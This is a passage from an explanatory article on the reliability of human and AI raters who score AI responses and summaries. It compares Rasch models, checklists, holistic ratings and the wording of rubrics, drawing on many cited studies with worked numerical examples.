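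A single model for all the summaries would be a better test. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried adding the system as a further facet, but the model could not estimate its effect, probably because each summary belongs to only one system, so the model cannot separate the summary's quality from the system's. Winsteps describes the same ambiguity for a student's ability and gender, and suggests estimating each student's ability first, then averaging by gender. Here, that would mean estimating every summary's quality on a common scale, with one severity per rater, and then averaging by system. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish present their results as a proof of concept, and the ranking should be read that way.

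### Human and AI raters of the same summaries

Using separate models is less of a problem when the analyst only wants to correlate the results, because a correlation does not depend on where each scale's zero lies. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted one model to eight human raters and another to 17 small AI raters. Both groups had scored 1,600 news summaries on four criteria.

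The human and AI estimates of quality had a correlation of only 0.372. Random error explains little of the disagreement. The estimates had a reliability of 0.859 for the human raters and 0.948 for the AI raters, and correcting for both raises the correlation only to about 0.41. The AI raters therefore distinguished between summaries very consistently, but largely on grounds that the people did not share. Much of the disagreement came from weak raters on both sides. With only the three human experts and the seven largest AI raters, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, the rank correlation rose from 0.371 to 0.688.

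Cong's team also asked whether people and AI raters had trouble with the same cases. For each summary and criterion, they averaged the distance between the actual scores and the model's predictions. They call this average residual hardness, and it is high when raters differ in ways that severity doesn't explain. The correlation between the two groups was only 0.145, or 0.170 when one model covered all the raters. Some of this weakness must be due to noise, since each human figure is based on only eight scores. But the groups also clearly differed by criterion. For factual consistency, 75% of cases counted as hard for the AI raters and 51% for the people, while for coherence the shares were 35% and 57%. A developer could use such results to decide which criteria need human raters.

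Both groups used all five scores, but Cong and colleagues forced the thresholds to be in order, so their analysis could not have revealed disordered ones. Sachdeva and Boudol's results suggest that disordered thresholds are worth checking for.

### Should the data fit the model?

When a Rasch model fits the data badly, its proponents keep the model and treat the poor fit as evidence of a problem with the criteria or the raters, whereas most statisticians would change the model. They keep it because, when the data do fit, a comparison between two responses doesn't depend on which raters judged them. Developers need this property when they have to combine labels from dozens of people.

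The price is an assumption that all raters are equally good at telling strong responses from weak ones. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, consider this unrealistic. Their model multiplies the log-odds by a discrimination value that depends on the rater and the criterion. Suppose two raters pass or fail responses, have the same average severity, and have discriminations of 2 and 0.5:

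| Response | Chance of a pass, discrimination 2 | Chance of a pass, discrimination 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One logit above the middle | 88% | 62% |
| One logit below the middle | 12% | 38% |

The second rater looks stricter on good responses and more lenient on bad ones, so a single severity figure can't describe the difference between them. Sunkavalli found something similar among AI raters of English essays. The AI raters were harsher on better essays in two of the four essay sets, showed the reverse pattern in the third, and showed neither pattern in the fourth.

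The model from Mignemi and colleagues also allows for a rater being harsh or lenient toward a particular response, and for one rating influencing the next. Estimating these effects takes much more data. For example, if a rater gives each response only one score, the model can hardly separate a reaction to that response from random error. If the rater scores several criteria and all the scores shift together, that suggests such a reaction, though the rater could also have been tired that day.

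The basic model is a sensible start for most labelling projects, and its infit and outfit statistics can help find raters who need retraining or removal. Its assumption that all raters discriminate equally well is hardest to defend for large groups of crowdworkers, some of whom guess. For these groups, a model that gives careless raters less influence is probably worth collecting the extra labels it needs.

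### What a severity correction leaves behind

Correcting for severity removes a rater's average strictness but not rater-by-response interaction, which is often larger. The HealthBench physicians differed so little in severity that even a perfect correction would have left their disagreements almost unchanged. The correction is likely to help more with scores from AI raters.

Sunkavalli measured how much error remains in AI raters' scores after correcting for severity. Using 100 essays with human scores, he estimated how far each AI rater was from the human average and subtracted that difference from its other scores. The typical error fell from 191 to 160 points on the 1,000-point scale, and some of the remaining error was in the human scores. Before the correction, the harshest of the cheaper AI raters wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600 and wrongly passed 1%. Afterward,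 it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still misjudged about a quarter of the essays.

The model also cannot detect errors or severity that all the raters share. If every rater wrongly believed that rice dries phones, the fit statistics would still look excellent. Sachdeva and Boudol could see that all nine AI raters flagged more readily than the median person only because they had human ratings to compare them with. A model fitted to the AI raters alone would have set their average severity to zero.

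## Splitting one judgment into smaller ones

Two equally strict raters can still give a response different overall scores because each decides which aspects count and how much. Developers can take this decision away from raters by asking about each aspect separately and combining the answers with a fixed formula.

Suppose raters A and B agree exactly on the accuracy and clarity of two responses. In their overall scores, A gives accuracy 80% of the weight and B gives it 40%:

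| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Overall score from A | Overall score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Y | 3 | 5 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

Rater A prefers X and rater B prefers Y, even though they agree about every part of the judgment, because they weight the parts differently. If they had scored each part separately and the developer had chosen the weights, they would not have disagreed.

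A developer can split a judgment coarsely or finely. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a rubric analytic if it asks for a score on each of several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, and atomic if it consists of yes/no statements about what a response does.

### When a sum is more reliable than one score

Separate scores can also average out a rater's mistakes. Suppose a rater gives k criterion scores, each containing an error with variance E. The variance of the summed errors consists of k variances of E each and k(k − 1) covariances of cE each, where c is the correlation between the rater's errors on different criteria. Dividing by k² gives the error variance of the mean:

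error variance of the mean = E × (1 + (k − 1)c) / k

Averaging scores on ten criteria cuts the error variance to a tenth if their errors are uncorrelated (c = 0), as averaging ten independent raters would, but doesn't reduce it at all if every score contains the same error (c = 1).

Suppose the true differences between responses have a variance of 0.5, and the error in any one score, overall or for a single criterion, has a variance of 1. One overall score then has a reliability of 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33. The mean of ten criterion scores has a reliability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 if c is 0, but only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.55) = 0.48 if c is 0.5. When c is 0.5, adding more criteria cannot raise the reliability above 0.50. The developer could also get 0.50 by asking two people for one overall score each.

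These figures assume that all ten criteria reflect the same underlying quality. Real criteria often don't, since an accurate response may be badly written. Averaging then shrinks the true differences between responses as well as the errors. If s is the correlation between responses' true scores on different criteria, the variance of the true differences falls to 0.5 × (1 + (k − 1)s) / k. For ten criteria, reliability is:

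| Correlation of errors (c) | All criteria reflect one quality (s = 1) | Partly different qualities (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Under these assumptions, the sum is more reliable than a single score only if s is greater than c. In the bottom right cell, the sum of ten scores is less reliable than a single score.

### The halo effect

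The halo effect raises c. A rater who likes a response's friendly tone may also give it higher scores for accuracy and completeness, so one error of judgment appears in several scores.

Criteria can correlate highly without a halo, because good responses are often good in several ways. A better test is to compare correlations within and between raters. If rater A's accuracy scores correlate more strongly with A's clarity scores than with rater B's clarity scores, the excess probably comes from A's general impressions. With s at 1 and c at 0.5 in the example above, the correlations would be 0.67 within a rater and 0.33 between raters.

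*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) studied a Dutch course whose examiners score doctors on a scale with six clinical items. The scale's internal consistency was 0.91, so only about 9% of the variance in the total was specific to single items. But when eight raters watched the same videos, one rater's total had a reliability of just 0.49, which means about 51% of its variance was error. At least 42% of the variance must therefore have come from errors that affected several items at once.

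This calculation is rough because the consistency figure comes from 144 live exams and the reliability figure from videos of 22 of them. Some of the error shared across items also came from some raters scoring more harshly than others. Still, Dankbaar and colleagues treat the strong correlations among the items as evidence of a coherent scale, but raters who scored every item from a general impression would produce the same pattern.

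Developers can weaken the halo effect by giving each criterion to a different rater. In the example, this would raise reliability from 0.48 to 0.83 with the same number of scores, but ten people would have to read every response. Ten overall scores from those people would be just as reliable, so the main advantage of separate criteria would be knowing what was wrong with a response. To use fewer raters, developers can have one person score every response on one criterion before starting the next, though that person may still remember their earlier impressions.

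### Judging long texts claim by claim

Long texts seem a good place to start splitting judgments, because a rater has to combine many small observations into one score. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested this on summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, which raters judged for faithfulness to the source. In 37 of 44 earlier papers where people evaluated long summaries, they judged the whole summary at once.

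Krishna's team split each summary sentence at conjunctions and punctuation, and three raters decided whether each resulting clause was faithful to the source text. A summary's score was the percentage of its clauses rated faithful. For the story summaries, the standard deviation between raters was 18.5 points out of 100 when raters scored whole summaries and 6.8 when they rated clauses. The average standard deviation over three sets of summaries fell from 14.0 to 7.8.

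A smaller spread between raters doesn't necessarily mean higher reliability. If most clauses are faithful, all the scores may bunch near the top, which would shrink the differences between summaries too. The whole-summary ratings of the stories also came from different raters in an earlier study. Krishna's team also had evidence that doesn't depend on the width of the scale. When they correlated the ratings of biomedical summaries with automatic quality measures, the average uncertainty in the correlations was 0.15 for clause ratings and 0.35 for whole-summary ratings.

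Rating individual clauses takes more work, but raters may not need to check every clause. Scores from a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as scores from all of them (a rank correlation of 0.89), although raters differed more from one another.

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) listed the facts in a reference summary, the example used for comparison, and crowdworkers decided whether each fact appeared in an AI system's summary. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75. It was 0.49 among crowdworkers in SummEval, an earlier collection that scored summaries on broad qualities, and 0.66 in RealSumm, which also used lists of facts. The three collections cover different summaries and raters, so the comparison is only suggestive.

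Adding up the verdicts barely raised agreement, with an alpha of 0.753 for single facts and 0.757 for whole summaries. This can happen when s is low, as it may well be here, since a summary that includes one fact can leave out the next. The improvement over SummEval therefore probably came from asking an easier question rather than from averaging out mistakes.

Splitting the judgment made the question easier but also changed it. When Liu and colleagues let people rate summaries freely against the article, those ratings had almost no correlation with ratings based on the reference summary. The free ratings correlated strongly with how much people liked the summaries without seeing the article, and people tended to like longer ones. Splitting removed this general preference from the labels, which helps a developer who wants to know whether a summary contains the right facts, but not one who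 wants to know which summary readers prefer.

### Checklists for AI responses

For shorter responses, developers often turn the user's request into a list of yes/no questions. If the user wants ten one-sentence hotel reviews, the checklist asks whether there are exactly ten and whether each is one sentence long. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared such checklists with overall scores from 1 to 5. Three experts used both methods to judge five models' responses to 50 instructions. The researchers then used each expert's results to determine which of two models had done better on each instruction, or whether they had tied.

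| Instructions | Kappa from overall scores | Kappa from checklists |
|---|---|---|
| 25 easy | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 25 hard | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| All 50 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

Agreement improved more on the easy instructions, although the paper's introduction suggests the opposite. Easy instructions in the full benchmark average 2.7 questions and hard ones 6.3, so the hard instructions should have gained more if checklists worked mainly by averaging out mistakes. Defining the criteria seems to have mattered more than the number of questions.

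Two features of the study favoured the checklists. The experts always gave their overall scores first, so they already knew the responses when they reached the checklists. They also had to consider inaccuracies in their overall scores, while the checklists covered only what the instruction explicitly asked for, so some of the extra agreement may have come from leaving out a difficult part of the judgment.

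*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found similar agreement when three people checked 100 pairs of responses against 2,443 checklist items, with a kappa of 0.62. That is higher than the 0.43 to 0.52 for overall preferences in several recent projects, but the study did not collect overall preferences on the same responses for comparison. An AI rater agreed well with the three people about whether responses showed expert depth but poorly about whether they had the right tone, which is still a vague question when it appears on a checklist.

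Allowing partial credit lowers agreement on individual criteria. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which tests AI-written research reports, agreement between AI and human raters (macro-F1) was 0.72 to 0.76 when the options were "met" and "not met", and 0.53 to 0.57 when there was a third option in between. Much of this gap may come from the number of options, since random guessing among equally common labels would score 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three. Higher agreement also doesn't mean that yes/no verdicts contain more information, because they give a nearly adequate response and a terrible one the same label.

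Listing the parts of a criterion in the instructions may not be enough to improve agreement. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that when AI raters saw the rubric as a list of sub-criteria, their agreement (alpha) fell from 0.577 to 0.556 on SummEval and from 0.375 to 0.358 on HealthBench.

### Reliable sums of unreliable verdicts

A sum score can be useful even when raters disagree about most of the criteria behind it. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) analysed 631 German students' answers to four economics and four medical tasks. Two to five people judged each answer on criteria such as whether it reached a clear conclusion or named a particular diagnosis. The researchers averaged each rater's verdicts into a sum score.

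| Task | Alpha for the sum score | Alpha for the criteria in it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-saving nudges | 0.65 | 0.04 to 0.65 |
| Pilots' strike | 0.67 | 0.25 to 0.64 |
| Moving a startup | 0.58 | 0.20 to 0.58 |
| Wind park | 0.71 | 0.23 to 0.63 |
| Breathing problems | 0.72 | 0.08 to 0.97 |
| Failing eyesight | 0.57 | −0.03 to 0.70 |
| Spider bite | 0.71 | −0.02 to 1.00 |
| Ear infection | 0.75 | 0.03 to 1.00 |

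In the four economics tasks, the first four in the table, agreement on the sum was at least as high as on any criterion in it. Baumartz and colleagues calculated the sum from the raters' separate verdicts, so the result supports splitting a judgment and adding up the parts, and counts against relying on any one part. They conclude that people agree more on a holistic assessment than on single criteria, but the raters never gave a holistic score.

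Agreement reached the level that Baumartz's team considers tentatively acceptable for 5 of 31 economics measures and 32 of 72 medical ones, or 3 of 27 and 29 of 68 without the sum scores. The three economics criteria that reached this level all assessed whether the student had made a serious attempt. A developer who wanted to know which answers contained a coherent economic argument would get very unreliable labels.

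Raters agreed more on the medical criteria, probably because many of these criteria were about whether the answer mentioned something specific. Rare labels also account for some of the low alphas. For one diagnosis in the spider-bite task, raters were unanimous on 96% of the answers, yet alpha was just below zero.

Alpha for the sum scores may be somewhat inflated. In about 6% of ratings, the rater decided that the student had not made a serious attempt, and every other criterion automatically got the lowest value. Raters easily agree on blank or irrelevant answers, and these differ so much from ordinary ones that even a few can raise alpha. Agreement on the ranking of serious answers could be lower.

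### Checklists and global ratings in medical exams

Medical schools have long compared checklists with global ratings, which score the quality of a whole performance or of a few broad aspects of it. Dankbaar's eight raters used both on the 22 videos. On the checklist, they marked whether the doctor had made each critical decision correctly and on time. In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, Read, Bell and colleagues (2015) had six experienced and six new raters watch 12 students do four tasks, such as stitching skin and putting a halter on a cow. *Ready to run the wards?* covers four clinical tasks done by future doctors.

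| Source | Performance | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dankbaar and colleagues | Emergency care | 0.30 (correct), 0.39 (on time) | 0.50 |
| Read and colleagues | Veterinary tasks, experienced raters | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Read and colleagues | Veterinary tasks, new raters | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| *Ready to run the wards?* | Taking a patient's history | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| *Ready to run the wards?* | Physical examination | 0.57 | 0.44 |
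| *Ready to run the wards?* | Presenting a case | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| *Ready to run the wards?* | Inserting a drip | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Only figures in the same row are comparable. Dankbaar's figures are reliabilities for one rater, Read's are for six raters and four tasks combined, and the last four rows show correlations between raters. Global ratings were more reliable in five of the seven rows, though some of the gaps are small.

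The veterinary study shows that checklists can do worse because they miss real differences between students. A student who stitches quickly and neatly gets the same ticks as one who fumbles until every step is done. For experienced raters, the variance between students was only 47 with the checklist, compared with 88 with the global scale. For new raters, it was 18 compared with 54. The checklist was actually less noisy than the global scale, with an unexplained variance of 99 compared with 113 for experienced raters, and 100 compared with 122 for new raters.

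This result supports coarse splitting over very fine splitting, but it is weak evidence about single overall scores, because Read's global scale had six to eight dimensions, each scored from 1 to 5. The checklists had eight to 40 yes/no items. The raters always filled in the checklist first, which may have made their global ratings more careful. If so, a developer could ask for a verdict on each criterion first and a broader score afterward.

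The checklists in Dankbaar's study may have been too easy. At the live exam, examiners had marked 93% of the critical decisions by the 22 filmed doctors as correct and on time, so there was little to distinguish the doctors. The raters also said they disagreed about which items were relevant, perhaps because they came from different medical specialties. Giving raters the same checklist doesn't ensure that they take an item seriously if they think it is pointless.

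Checklist items can use a graded scale instead of yes/no answers. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians doing heart scans, the checklist was more reliable than the global rating. The checklist items used a five-point scale, which may have preserved differences that yes/no answers would have lost.

The reliability of separate scores also depends on what each one measures. AAC&U's *VALUE Research Hub*, a collection of research summaries from a US association of universities, describes a study of student speeches. Reliability between raters was 0.63 for the holistic score, 0.65 for visual aids, 0.41 for persuasion and 0.23 for word choice. Splitting would help a developer who wanted to assess visual aids but not one who mainly cared about persuasion. In the study of Chinese learners' stories, single dimensions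 were less reliable than the overall score.

Results from medical exams may not apply to AI responses. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) reports that the US National Institutes of Health raised a similar objection. It refused to rate parts of grant proposals separately because no study had compared separate ratings with overall ratings on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes designed two studies to make that comparison. AI developers can run their own on AI responses, ideally with half the raters giving the overall score first and half giving it last.

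As in the exams, a basic checklist can probably separate bad responses from adequate ones but not adequate ones from excellent ones, because strong models, like experienced doctors, meet most simple requirements.

### What the parts leave out

Some qualities belong to the whole response. Each paragraph of a report can be accurate while the report contradicts itself, and a story can have good sentences but no plot. Royce Sadler, who studies educational assessment, argues that judging by criteria set in advance often leads to unsound judgments. He contrasts this with judging the whole first and then explaining the reasons. That can reveal qualities nobody thought to list, but it again lets each rater choose what counts.

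*RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, shows how a bad answer can score well. If the correct answer is "A, B, C, D, E", a model might write "A, A, A, B, B, B, C, C, C, D, D, D". Everything in this answer is correct, and it covers four of the five points, so it gets 100% for precision and 80% for coverage. Neither score penalises the repetition. The benchmark therefore adds an informativeness score based on correctness, completeness and brevity together, which brings back a small holistic judgment.

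Scores based on the share of correct claims have a related weakness. If one of ten claims in a summary is wrong, the summary scores 90%. Adding ten trivial but correct claims raises the score to 95%, though the error remains and the summary is worse. Counting facts from a reference summary avoids this problem but rewards length, because a longer summary can include more of the facts. Liu's team therefore also calculated a version of the score that penalises summaries longer than the reference.

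Splitting also adds a new source of variation, the person who chooses the parts. *QAPyramid* (2024) points out that people who divide reference summaries into facts put different amounts of content into each fact. Liu's team accepts that its lists are partly subjective but argues that this doesn't favour any system, since every system is judged against the same list. But a different list could produce a different ranking. To measure this effect, a developer would need two people to write lists independently for the same prompts.

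### Choosing the weights

A fixed formula stops raters from choosing their own weights, so somebody else has to choose them. Under the earlier rubric for the wet phone, the response recommending rice got three points for telling the user to switch the phone off. Suppose another response forgets this but earns two points for warning against charging the phone and one for not recommending rice:

| Points for switching off, charging and rice | Response with rice | Response without switching off |
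|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 |

The two responses tie with the original weights, and either can win if the weights change. If raters agreed on every verdict, each set of weights would give a perfectly reliable ranking, but that reliability wouldn't show which ranking is right. Equal weighting is also a choice. Krishna's team counted every clause equally but noted that some may matter more. Under equal weights, getting a minor character's job wrong lowers a summary's score as much as getting the ending wrong.

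Adding points also assumes that strengths can make up for weaknesses. A response that met all three phone criteria and then suggested drying the phone in a hot oven would get full marks. If the developer added a criterion about ovens, the response would still lose only a few points unless failing that criterion set the whole score to zero.

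## How the wording of a rubric changes ratings

After choosing the criteria and their weights, a developer still has to word each criterion. Take "gives an adequate safety warning". One rater may pass any response that mentions electricity, while another may expect an explicit warning against charging the wet phone. The developer can make the criterion clearer in several ways, and in theory each reduces a different part of the variance:

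| Change to the criterion | Example | Variance it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Describe each score | "2 = warns against charging but doesn't say for how long" | Rater severity, and differences in how far apart raters place the scores |
| Add examples | A borderline response with its correct score and the reason for it | Rater by criterion (being stricter on this criterion than on others) |
| Make it specific to the task | "Warns against charging the wet phone" instead of "mentions relevant risks" | Rater by prompt (expecting different things from an answer to this question) |
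| Use factual terms | "Says how long to wait before charging" instead of "is sufficiently cautious" | Rater by response (reacting differently to a particular response) |

Rewording a rubric can't remove much occasion noise, because a tired rater can misread even a clear criterion. It can also make the labels less informative. If a criterion becomes so simple that every response passes, raters will agree perfectly, but the labels won't distinguish between responses.

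In *The use of scoring rubrics* (2007), Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics in education and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they score each dimension separately, are specific to the topic, and come with examples, rater training or both. They also concluded that a rubric does not by itself make judgments valid.

### Visible features and matters of judgment

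Raters tend to agree more about things they can point to in a text. *Autorubric* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash check research reports from three AI systems against 931 criteria. The two AI raters disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on 14% to 15% of verdicts about listing items or going into depth. Part of this gap could come from pass rates, because raters rarely disagree about a criterion that nearly every report meets. Critical analysis may also be hard to judge however the criterion is worded. In HealthBench, evaluative wording explained little of the physicians' disagreement.

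*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly found that AI raters matched people most closely when the description of a score named something a reader can see, as with verbosity.

Factual wording can also fail to test whether the advice is correct. The criterion "Says how long to wait before charging" is easy to check, but a response that recommends waiting two minutes would pass even if that is too short.

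Raters tend to use the scores that a rubric describes. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored 30 Korean essays on 16 criteria, using a rubric that described only some of the possible scores. Of their 1,440 scores, 47 (3%) fell between the described ones. A ten-point scale that describes only 0 and 10 may therefore work almost like a yes/no question. For one criterion, whether the style suited the genre, the rubric described only 0 and 5, and 70 of the 72 ratings of AI-written essays were 5. The readers agreed almost completely, but their ratings could hardly show which of these essays had the better style.

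### A rewritten rubric for human raters

In *Using Rater Cognition to Improve Generalizability of an Assessment of Scientific Argumentation*, Borowiec and Castle (2019) measured how rewriting a rubric changed the variance components of human ratings. Raters scored arguments by children in grades 4 to 6 on questions such as whether a block of clay keeps its volume when rolled into a ball. Interviews with five raters showed that they disagreed about whether a calculation counted as evidence or reasoning, and that they struggled to give high scores to well-argued wrong answers. All five relied heavily on the rubric's examples, and one suggested that it had too few of incorrect arguments.

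Borowiec and Castle then added annotated examples and explained what counted as evidence and as reasoning for each question. They also split the single score into separate scores for evidence and reasoning. Four new raters scored 84 students' answers to four questions, first with the old rubric and then with the new one.

| Component | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.072 | 0.103 |
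| Question | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Student by question | 0.106 | 0.144 |
| Rater | 0.044 | 0.039 |
| Student by rater | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Question by rater | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| Remainder | 0.220 | 0.215 |

With four raters and four questions, reliability for ranking students rose from 0.62 to 0.66. Training labels are closer to one rater's score for one answer. Based on the components in the table, the reliability of such a score for ranking answers to the same question rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

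Reliability rose because the scores differed more from answer to answer, not because the raters disagreed less. The four components that involve raters add up to 0.280 for the old rubric and 0.309 for the new one. Splitting the score in two may have caused this wider spread, but the raters also had more practice by the time they used the new rubric.

The question-by-rater component grew from zero to 0.044 with the new rubric, although the rubric's specific directions for each question should have reduced it. Raters may have interpreted the new directions differently, but with only four raters and four questions, the increase could also be due to chance. Borowiec and Castle also compared the raters' scores with their own. When they added the evidence and reasoning scores together, accuracy was about the same with both rubrics.

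### Examples for AI raters

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) edited the rubrics that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B used to score school essays and to judge how well AI responses followed instructions. People had already labelled the same texts with the original rubrics and never saw the edited ones, so the results show whether an edit brings AI raters closer to existing human labels, but not whether it helps people agree with each other.

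Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement, is 1 if two sets of scores rank every pair of texts in the same order and −1 if they rank every pair in opposite orders. The table shows agreement with people before and after the researchers added three scored examples. For the essay criteria, they also added background information, such as how the examples had been chosen and how to score unfinished essays.

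| Type of label | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay criteria (average of 13) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Overall score for following instructions | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Checklist for following instructions | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The additions helped GPT-4o on all 13 essay criteria but made no difference to Llama on average. The gains in the second row were not statistically significant. The checklist examples may not have helped because they came from other tasks with different questions. Explaining the examples may also matter. Huynh's team cut the 10 to 18 examples in the original essay rubrics to three. GPT-4o's agreement with people then fell for the two essay topics whose examples came with explanations and rose for the one whose examples did not.

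The largest effect came from the number of questions per request, not their wording. When GPT-4o answered all the checklist questions in one request instead of one at a time, tau fell from 0.46 to 0.17 because its answers were heavily skewed towards "yes".

Huynh and colleagues also suggest that complex criteria lower agreement. For the essay topic with the most complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o matched human ratings better on most separate criteria than on the overall score. For the two topics with simpler overall rubrics, it usually matched them better on the overall score. But Llama matched human ratings best on the overall score even with the complicated rubric, so the evidence for this explanation is weak. Analytic rubrics, which score each criterion separately, did not reliably beat holistic ones. For instruction following, overall scores matched human ratings better than checklists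 did. Part of that gap may be due to ties, because a checklist with two or three questions gives many responses the same score, which limits how high tau can go.

*ResearchRubrics* found small gains from examples as well. The experts who wrote its criteria often included examples in brackets, and the researchers had a model delete them for comparison. Agreement between an AI rater and people on met/not met verdicts (macro-F1) was 1 to 3 points higher with the examples than without. The people had presumably seen the examples when they gave their verdicts, so some of the gain may come from giving the AI rater the same instructions as the people.

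Adding examples to a rubric can also change scores without making them more accurate. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, had five models apply human-written rubrics with and without scored examples. On summaries from SummEval, the models gave the same score both times in only 37% to 73% of cases, but the examples had no consistent effect on how well the models' scores matched people's. A developer who adds examples should therefore test more than one set, because the choice of examples can also affect the ratings.

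### Criteria written or expanded by a model

Task-specific rubrics take a lot of work because someone has to write one for every prompt. Many developers have a model write them or expand short human-written criteria, but these rubrics can be much worse than ones people write.

In *ResearchRubrics*, a model expanded each criterion to about 100 words. Agreement between AI and human raters on met/not met verdicts then fell by 19 to 22 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, little better than random guessing. Much of the drop came from the model's instructions, which were to make terms more precise but also to "add any information that may be missing". For example, the model might expand "warns against charging the phone" to include a 48-hour wait, the risk of a short circuit and a note on wireless chargers. A response with a plain warning would meet the original criterion but might fail the expanded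 one. The AI raters were therefore judging different requirements from those the human raters had presumably used.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, compared human-written and model-written rubrics directly. Their benchmark contains 1,147 pairs of responses with a known preferred response, many chosen because the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. Two people judged 100 of the pairs with each kind of rubric, and so did Gemini:

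| Rater | Human-written rubric | Rubric written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% correct | 61% correct |
| Gemini | 83% correct | 54% correct |

Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The 92% would mean little if the rubric writers had known which response was preferred, because they could have chosen criteria that only that response met. Zhang's team tried to prevent this by showing the writers only the prompt. Two people wrote rubrics independently, and a senior reviewer merged them. The team later tested some rubrics on other responses to check that they could tell good ones from bad. This might have pushed the criteria towards known preferences, but these were only spot checks. The pairs also come from public datasets, so the precaution works only if nobody looked up the answers. A leak seems unlikely to explain the whole 31-point gap.

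The gap between generated and human rubrics is mostly due to which criteria they contain, and much less to wording. Zhang and colleagues found that rubrics from five automatic methods contained only 26% to 54% of the criteria in the human rubrics. In one prompt, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate, but the generated one checked the arithmetic and so favoured a response that assumed 3%.

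The human raters did not judge the pairs without a rubric, so it is unclear whether the generated rubrics misled them or just failed to help. AI raters usually did slightly better with generated rubrics than with none. On the full benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash was correct 56% of the time without a rubric, 58% with one it generated itself and 85% with one written by humans.

The results also provide little information about reliability under the generated rubrics. If two raters are each correct on 92% of pairs, they must agree on at least 84% of them. If each is correct on 61%, they could disagree often, or they could give the same wrong answers because they both followed a bad rubric.

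### Rewriting disputed criteria

Disagreement between raters can show a developer which criteria need rewriting. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim tested this with five AI raters: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. An AI editor first split each rubric into clauses. The raters judged a small set of texts on every clause, and the editor rewrote the clauses they disagreed about most, adding examples where it could. As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of randomly chosen other clauses. The results for SummEval were:

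| Rubric | Agreement among AI raters (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.069, while rewriting other clauses had almost no effect, so the improvement came from fixing the right clauses, not just from adding examples or having a model polish the text. But the AI raters' agreement with the experts did not improve. Han and Kim point out that the editor never saw any human labels, so it had no information about which reading of an unclear clause the experts intended. If an editor defines "adequate warning" as "mentions electricity", all five raters may agree on a reading that no expert intended.

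The experiment could not have detected much improvement, though. It compared the experts with the average of the five AI raters, and averaging had already removed most of the raters' individual noise. By the usual formula for averaging raters, a rise in alpha from 0.577 to 0.646 raises the reliability of a five-rater average only from about 0.87 to 0.90. Even if the rewrite had removed only noise, tau would have risen by less than 0.01, well within the experiment's margin of error. A developer who uses one AI rater instead of five might benefit more.

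The method had no clear effect on the other two datasets. On HealthBench, the editor rewrote only five of 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the test cases. On USR, a collection of chatbot conversations, alpha rose by 0.027, too little to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

They also had the editor rewrite whole rubrics, with instructions not to add requirements. This changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every dataset. Together with the large drop in *ResearchRubrics*, this result suggests that a model can safely rephrase criteria as long as it doesn't add to them.

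### AI raters that misread the criterion

Better wording helps only if the rater follows it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small AI model, Qwen2.5-7B, did so by reversing the meaning of HealthBench criteria. The rater judged the same response against the original and the reversed criterion. Its verdict should have changed every time, but it changed in only 17% of cases for responses from one model and 32% for responses from another.

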